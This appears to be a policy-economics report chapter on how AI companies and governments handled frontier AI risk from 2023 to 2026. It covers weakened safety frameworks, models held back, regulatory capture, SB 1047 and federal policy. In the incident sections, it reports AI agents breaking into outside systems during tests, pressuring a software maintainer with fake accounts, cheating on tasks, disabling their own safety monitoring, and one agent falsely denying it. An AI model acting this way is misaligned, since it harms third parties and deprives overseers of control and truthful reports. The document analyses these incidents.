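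Hausman's results are least reassuring when AI companies are racing each other. Reactor owners all sell the same electricity and get no special reward for being first. An AI company that expects the next system to decide the race has less reason to protect its ordinary future earnings, like the owner of a plant that is about to close. If a regulator could take unsafe models off the market, AI companies would lose money when they failed inspections, as reactor owners do. This threat would help only if the inspections could detect the danger.

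Konisky and Teodoro's explanation of weak enforcement probably applies better to frontier AI, because it doesn't depend on how often accidents happen or how far the harm spreads. A government that built frontier AI for national security would be at least as hard to fine or shut down as the Navy, and secrecy would make its mistakes harder to find. A private developer could gain some of the same protection if the armed forces depended on its models.

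## How have AI companies handled risk since 2023?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary promises to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody could fine a company for breaking these promises, so the promises are a reasonable first test of the three predictions that firms relax burdensome promises rivals do not match, protect customers better than third parties, and disclose bad news late.

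### Promises to governments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models by attacking them. Two researchers separately answered every question for each of the 16 companies, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Apple 13.

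Scores on individual questions are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-made sound and images, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them made no such models and so had nothing to label.

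A company may score zero on a promise it kept but did not disclose, especially on security, where publishing the details could help thieves. It may also get full marks for something it would have done anyway. The study is therefore better evidence of which promises companies find easy to keep than of whether they relax the hard ones.

The promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were potentially much more expensive. Sixteen companies signed at the time and four later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

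Many signatories did not publish a safety framework. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a campaign group, found that most of the original 16, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Later that year, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of 20 signatories still without a framework, including all three Chinese companies. Competition is a poor excuse, because writing a framework costs a large company almost nothing.

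*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so many of the gaps in companies' frameworks were ones a rival had already filled.

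None of the 12 companies reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Nine scored zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories, and all 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies promised in their frameworks, not what they did, and one of the researchers had helped to write the standard they used. But readers can easily check their main complaint, which is that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" when they discuss pausing. With that wording, a company could decide not to pause without breaking its promise.

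### How the safety frameworks changed

Anthropic has weakened its safety commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of these industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

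The company's reason is that if careful developers paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told Time magazine, in a remark Semafor quotes, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This closely matches the first prediction, with two complications. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had become much of a burden, since the company admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The old promise was also less absolute than it sounded. Stelling and colleagues point out that it already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, provided that the company acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

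Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case according to the theory. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

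In exchange, Anthropic now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the outside experts who review the risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that the company did not lower any existing protection. Many outsiders who follow the company closely were harsher and concluded that it broke its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic arguably replaced a promise about what it would do with easier-to-keep promises about what it would tell people.

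OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, adding that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. OpenAI had also dropped an earlier plan for a team to look for new kinds of risk.

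Google DeepMind made a similar change between the second and third versions of its framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the third version lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. The company also removed a numerical example from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Unlike Anthropic, it published no clear justification for the changes.

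| Company | When its framework lets rivals' conduct matter | Limits on this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals have strong safeguards | It may still choose to pause in other cases |
| OpenAI | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The four conditions above |
| Google DeepMind | It may justify a release by the small risk it adds to what competitors already offer | No set method for weighing the risk |

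Clauses like these can weaken standards even if every company follows its own rules. Suppose five companies each release a model that makes a catastrophe 10 per cent more likely than it already was, and each calls the increase marginal. After the fifth release, the risk is about 1.61 times (1.1⁵) its starting level. OpenAI's fourth condition would slow this, as long as the company judged its rivals' safeguards honestly.

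The clauses make more sense for some dangers than for others. If a widely available model already explains how to make a certain weapon, a second model that can do the same adds little danger, and withholding it mainly puts the careful firm at a disadvantage. But with loss of control, every new system is another chance for an accident. The frameworks are also weakest on this risk, with a median score of 6 per cent for measures against it.

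### Models the companies held back

The companies have sometimes behaved better than their documents required. In April 2026, two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of selling it to everyone. The model's hacking skills were unusual at the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that Mythos Preview was the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

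On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the work until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

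Later that month OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

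OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the shelving probably lost it weeks of sales and wasted some training. Rivals went ahead in the meantime, and in late October the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon first among the leading models. In November it ranked OpenAI second, so the delay had not done lasting damage to the company's position.

OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The extra precautions may also reduce how much research it can do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If that overhead applied to all of OpenAI's research, the same chips would do about 17 per cent less work (100 ÷ 120 is about 83 per cent).

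The cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate. It gave up sales to the general public, but the organisations with access could still use the model, and Anthropic kept what it had learned from building it. News that a model is too dangerous to sell freely also helps advertise it.

Fear of the law alone could explain some of this restraint. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues find it unclear what would count as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). A $1 million fine wouldn't stop a company from making a $5 billion release, but the prospect of a scandal that led to stricter laws or frightened investors might. OpenAI had reason to avoid such a scandal, since an attorney general was investigating it and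 it had shares to sell.

The timing of each decision and the kind of danger involved help to separate the companies' motives. OpenAI slowed down after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another accident would have been especially expensive. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview before that summer's incidents, so fear of the reaction to them can't explain its decision. OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that deceives its users and ignores its instructions is a bad product. A model that is very good at hacking mostly threatens people who never bought it, so the limits on Mythos Preview and the August slowdown are better evidence of concern for outsiders than the shelving of Astra.

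So the first prediction is right about what companies promised but only partly right about what they did. All three leading companies included provisions about their rivals in their frameworks. But OpenAI kept a promise that required it to slow Astra, and later held back a finished model while Google went ahead. These delays lasted weeks or months, and no company has yet given up a year's lead.

Both firms now argue that long pauses have to be shared. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed common limits and described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). That fits Gan's finding about companies that slow down alone.

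### Customers and strangers

It is harder to test whether firms protect their customers better than other people, because no company publishes what it spends on protecting each group. The survey that found most machine-learning researchers wanted more safety research had produced nearly the same result a year earlier. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model. It also argues that a start-up burning through its investors' money worries more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in finding that the market neglects large risks, though the press reports don't depend on his opinion.

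The frameworks are also stronger on security than on preventing misuse. A framework that combined the best practices from all of them would score 74 per cent of the available marks for keeping models secure, mainly from thieves, but 40 per cent for preventing misuse after release. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because cybersecurity is an older field with established methods. Self-interest would produce the same pattern, since the company itself loses when a model is stolen, while misuse often harms people outside it.

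The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides more direct evidence. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that it happened while the company was running its models with reduced safeguards to measure the full extent of their hacking skills. Hugging Face had no part in the test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar accidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta's and Google's models also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked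 three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Such tests are meant to protect the public, but they create an ordinary externality when the developer saves time and money by isolating a test less thoroughly and someone else suffers the break-in. OpenAI's internal safeguards also lagged behind its models. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that when two outside researchers began examining these safeguards, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

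Government bodies, like profit-seeking firms, can fail to isolate the models they test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and its internet access on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

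Customers haven't always fared well either. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

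An agent that cheats usually harms the person who gave it the task, so the cheating rate mostly measures how well firms protect their customers. Competition does not seem to remove such faults reliably, since even Google's two models have rates that differ by a factor of eight. Customers may not notice the cheating, or may accept it from a cheaper model. OpenAI's first release after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra had the best result, which suggests that companies can reduce the problem when they try. The harm to children and other users that state attorneys general are investigating also suggests that firms sometimes neglect their own customers.

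The evidence slightly favours the second prediction. Most of the known break-ins harmed strangers, and the companies added stronger controls only afterwards. But there is no comparable count of harm to customers, and OpenAI did accept expensive monitoring that protects strangers. The record contains no case of a firm acting as quickly for strangers as for paying users without legal pressure, which would have counted against the prediction.

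### When the companies told the public

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The victim of a breach needs to know quickly so that it can find out what the intruder saw and fix the vulnerability.

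Some of the delay may have been due to ignorance, as when OpenAI's engineers missed the meaning of the Hugging Face traffic. A company that monitors its agents poorly will report late even if it is honest. But its honesty does little to help the victim, and the company decides how much to spend on monitoring.

A simple calculation shows when a firm that cares only about itself would speak up. Let C be what disclosure costs it, F the extra cost if somebody else exposes the incident after the firm has kept quiet, and p the chance of that exposure. Silence costs p(C + F) on average, so the firm gains by disclosing only when

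p > C / (C + F)

If being caught hiding bad news adds three times the harm of the news itself, the firm is better off disclosing whenever the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's computers, so the chance is fairly high, and admitting to one is weak evidence of the firm's character. Disclosing misbehaviour that stays inside the company is better evidence, because outsiders would probably never find it.

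OpenAI has disclosed some incidents of that second kind. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. By then OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

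Outside pressure makes this openness harder to interpret. The Federal Trade Commission demanded documents the same month, which raised the chance that any secret would come out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, had already recommended that developers investigate such incidents, so the company may have been moving towards openness anyway.

Anthropic disclosed its four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. In a detailed and unflattering assessment, it judged that its models had misbehaved by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. After the British test, it called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A firm that wanted only to protect its sales could have blamed only the faulty set-up.

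The number of incidents each company discloses is a poor basis for ranking them. OpenAI's 19 cases and Anthropic's four cover different kinds of event, and a firm that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will seem worse than one that does neither. The record also omits any incident a company has hidden, so the known delays probably make firms look more open than they are.

The third prediction fits the Medicare breach well but the later disclosures less well. By the autumn, both companies were publishing embarrassing details that outsiders might never have found, some of them about recent events. They did so after a summer of break-ins, when regulators were already asking questions. By then, a foreign government had waited at least two months to hear that an AI agent had been inside its systems.

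## Who has shaped the rules for AI companies?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Most of the leading AI companies opposed the bill or belonged to trade groups that did, and the governor vetoed it. Public choice theory predicts that governments will follow organised interests, and the veto looks like a clear example, although many of the bill's opponents said that the big AI companies were secretly behind the bill.

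### Burdening rivals or avoiding rules

An established company can gain from politics by getting a rule that burdens its smaller rivals, the case George Stigler made famous, or by preventing any rule. A fixed cost hurts smaller rivals more, but the established company pays it too. If a safety law would cost it $10 million a year, it should support the law only if it expects to win more than that in business from its weakened rivals, and fight it otherwise.

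For catastrophic risk, it is probably more dangerous for companies to block a law than to shape it to keep out newcomers. A law meant to keep out newcomers may reduce customers' choice of products but still require useful tests. If companies block the law, customers keep that choice, but nobody has to run the tests.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for an odd alliance in the American South. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

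The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this account to AI. It casts large AI companies as the bootleggers and safety advocates as the Baptists, though it accepts that many of the advocates are sincere. Prices for generative AI of a given quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, which gives the companies a motive to support expensive rules that could protect them from cheaper rivals. They may also help write a rule because they fear a harsher one.

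The theory explains who supports a rule but not whether the rule is good. A company that makes seat belts profits from seat-belt laws, which also save lives. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance. An investor may oppose a law only to avoid the cost, but the case against it can become more respectable when a researcher who sincerely fears for open-source software opposes it too.

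### What SB 1047 required

Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, as well as some expensive modifications of those models. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from attacks on vital systems or from certain crimes by a model acting with little supervision.

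Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent that harm. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, required yearly outside audits from 2026, and protected employees who told the state about dangers. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the detailed regulations, and no member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

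The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The limit was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the limits would be $100 million and $300 million, which would not deter a company from a release worth $5 billion. But a court could also order the company to stop, which would put the whole $5 billion at risk.

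SB 1047 would probably have been of little use against start-ups, because its $100 million threshold would have exempted most of them. The California Assembly's privacy committee called the requirements "not onerous" partly for this reason. The bill might still have disadvantaged a company just above the threshold, because the same audit would have taken a larger share of its budget than of Google's.

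### The fight over the bill

No large technology company publicly supported SB 1047, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic either lobbied against it or belonged to groups that did. The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator claimed to speak for "the little guy" and described the bill as a way for market leaders to keep out competitors. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in technology. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters in which they said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

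SB 1047's supporters included several large unions, more than 180 artists, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and a few AI start-ups, according to *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post by supporters. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, gave the bill a lukewarm endorsement.

Anthropic first asked for extensive changes. The Nation (2024) reports that the most important was to replace what it called "broad pre-harm enforcement" with a duty to write safety plans. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", according to Pluribus News. So the company that came closest to supporting the bill had first helped to weaken it. Anthropic may also have stood to gain, because it already had a safety framework and the law would have made its rivals write one. That is a mild form of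 bootlegging, and the requirement would have made the rivals more careful.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* argues that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google disproved the charge that the bill was a plot by big AI companies. Their opposition is strong evidence against that charge, since companies don't usually spend money fighting bills they want passed.

It is harder to show that the companies' opposition killed SB 1047. Google spent a record $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, but Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) connects this spending with a different bill, which would have made platforms pay news outlets. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed SB 1047, and The American Prospect reports that her household had investments worth between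 $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those investments gave her a conflict of interest, but she might have opposed the bill without them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

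The first objection is an argument for a broader law, but the veto left both large and small models without one. A broader law would also have imposed duties on the small companies that the threshold protected. Newsom began his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Internet companies gave his campaign $326,000 in 2021, according to GovTech, but even without donations a governor has reason to care about an industry that employs his voters and pays taxes to his state. The veto gave most of the large companies what they wanted, though nobody has shown that their lobbying caused it.

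The legislature tried again in 2025 with a milder bill, SB 53, which became law. Before passing it, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

### How experts say companies gain influence

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define regulatory capture as industry influence that results in a policy that harms the public interest. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with policy experts, mostly American, from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They asked which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy.

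| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and access to computers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or publicising only favourable ones | 9 |
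| Status | Relying on the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Submitting more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Agenda-setting includes telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, and publishing safety frameworks that lawmakers may then use as a model. A good framework can help, and Wei and colleagues stress that industry influence isn't always harmful. But a law that only copies what companies already do will not make them any safer.

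Most of the experts worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought this made no sense because the cost of training a model, which could be $1 billion, already keeps most newcomers out. Most did not think that companies had yet captured American AI policy. These opinions come from a small group that included nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, and such companies might have described their own motives more favorably.

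Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), make a much stronger claim, calling capture an emergency. They list 27 mechanisms and find 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. But their list includes exaggerating what AI can do and complaining about unfair rules, which companies may do without changing any policy. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they initially agreed on no mechanism, though they later settled their differences. The study shows the variety of tactics journalists report but doesn't attempt to measure how much capture occurs.

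### What companies tell regulators in writing

American agencies must usually invite public comments before they make a rule. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the industry understands. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this idea on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments, then removed very short ones, duplicates and attachments. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

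Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. The researchers' statistical model, which controls for comment length, implies about four citations in a typical business comment, compared with nearly seven for a trade association, nine for a campaign group or other civil society organisation, and ten for a university. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, which suggests that companies leave some legal arguments to the groups that represent them.

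Businesses were also no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with information. This fits Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which nine interviewees raised the selective use of information and only one raised information overload. A company that can meet officials in private has less need to write a well-sourced public comment. But Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, and a company can influence an agency without citing anything.

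### Washington and the midterms

Brice (2024) points out in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that SB 1047 would have set a national standard in practice, because Congress had passed no comparable law. Many of the bill's opponents said they wanted a federal law instead. A federal law can override state laws (pre-emption). Companies have a fair argument for this, since state legislatures considered more than 1,500 AI bills in a single year, and 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. But if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them, companies will have no rules to follow.

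In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which several large technology companies supported. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Marsha Blackburn, who sponsored the amendment to remove it, represents Tennessee, which had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funds from some states. A president can't repeal state laws, so the order gave the industry only part of what the ban would have.

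Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying of all kinds, more than any other company. In California, technology companies spent $39 million on state politics, according to Pasadena Now's *Big Tech Joins Big Oil As Big CA Politics Spenders* (2026).

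These sums are small compared with what is at stake. In Tullock's model, five companies competing for a $10 billion licence would spend $8 billion between them, about 60 times what Washington's AI lobbyists earned. One reason may be that blocking a law is cheaper than winning a licence. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and a governor or president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages.

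Rival groups also raised money for the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Main donors | Announced funding | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | More than $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | Light national rules instead of state ones |
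| Meta's super PACs | Meta | Tens of millions of dollars | State candidates friendly to the industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Stronger AI safeguards |

The figure for Meta comes from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. AI companies funded both sides, but based on these announced sums, the groups that want lighter rules had at least five times as much money as Anthropic gave the other side.

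Election victories are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because donors like to support candidates likely to win anyway. Money can also influence politicians before anyone spends it. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

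### Ball's case against the usual suspects

Ball accepts that some technology companies have used existing rules to their advantage. But they have seldom sought new ones to keep out competitors. Ball worries more about the professions that AI threatens, and cites a Nevada bill that would have required professionals to review some AI work. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts openly instead of leaving them to an agency.

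The table compares what organised groups wanted with what they got.

| Dispute | What organised groups wanted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Most large AI companies wanted to stop or weaken it | Weakened, then vetoed |
| Digital copies of performers, California, 2024 | The actors' union wanted limits | Became law |
| Labels on AI-made content, California, 2024 | Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted a requirement | Failed |
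| Limits on social media companies, California, 2024 | A technology trade group opposed them | Became law |
| Ban on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | Several large technology companies wanted it | The Senate removed it |

The record mostly supports Ball's claim about technology companies. Sam Altman's call for regulation at a Senate hearing in May 2023 made many people suspect he was attempting capture, as Fortune (2024) reports, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year. The labelling bill described in KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* is a partial exception, because its three corporate supporters already belonged to a group developing a standard for such labels. Companies also seek special treatment through weaker rules. Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited Cédric O, a former French minister who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied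 for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company.

There is less evidence that threatened professions have shaped the rules. Actors won laws that protect their income, but a rule against copying a person without consent also has an obvious moral justification. Some of the same unions supported SB 1047, perhaps partly because slower AI development would protect jobs. If so, they fit the role of the bootleggers better than the AI companies do. But the bill failed, and it would not have required any professional to review anything.

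Organised groups lost three of the five disputes in the table, so the prediction that rules follow their interests is only partly right. They did better when a safety law directly threatened the leading AI companies. Technology companies suffered all three defeats, and in two of them, over social media and the ban on state AI laws, their opponents included parents, artists or the states. People worried about catastrophic risk have fewer such allies, because nobody can yet identify a victim.

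### A company with something to gain and an official who can be moved

Supporters of regulation see capture as another market failure, in which a company that ignores harm to strangers also pays to keep the right to ignore it. In the trillion-dollar example, banning the dangerous release would cost the company $4 billion, so it would gain by spending up to that amount to prevent a ban. The ban would save everyone else about $99 billion, but that is only roughly $12 per person worldwide, too little to make most people organise.

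Public choice theorists reply that the company's money would achieve nothing if officials didn't respond to it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, predicts that companies like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to restrain them, and therefore prefers that courts apply existing general laws. But this remedy works only against companies that want new rules, and a company that wants none would welcome it, especially since the company couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe.

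State ownership wouldn't end the lobbying either. A national AI project's contractors, staff and home region would gain from its growth. The project might also escape rules more easily than a company, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did when Congress exempted one of its dams.

Regulatory capture needs both a company with something to gain and an official who can be influenced, so evidence of capture doesn't show whether companies or governments are the worse custodians of AI risk. The kind of capture is more informative. So far, the leading AI companies have mostly used their influence to weaken or prevent rules, which makes the lack of a strong regulator a greater danger than a regulator that shuts out competitors. That could change if governments began to license frontier developers, because a licence that only a few companies could hold would be worth far more to them than defeating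 a bill like SB 1047.

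## How have governments handled AI risk since 2023?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about the most powerful AI models they were training. No AI system had caused a disaster, so the order counts against the prediction that governments act only after visible harm. But the order lasted less than 15 months, and later federal policy fits the prediction better. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides the main evidence since 2023 on whether governments use their powers over AI for political ends.

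### An order that lasted 15 months

Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report their plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. The order gave officials information but no power to stop a model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

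President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had never voted on the reporting duty, so he could end it by signing an order of his own.

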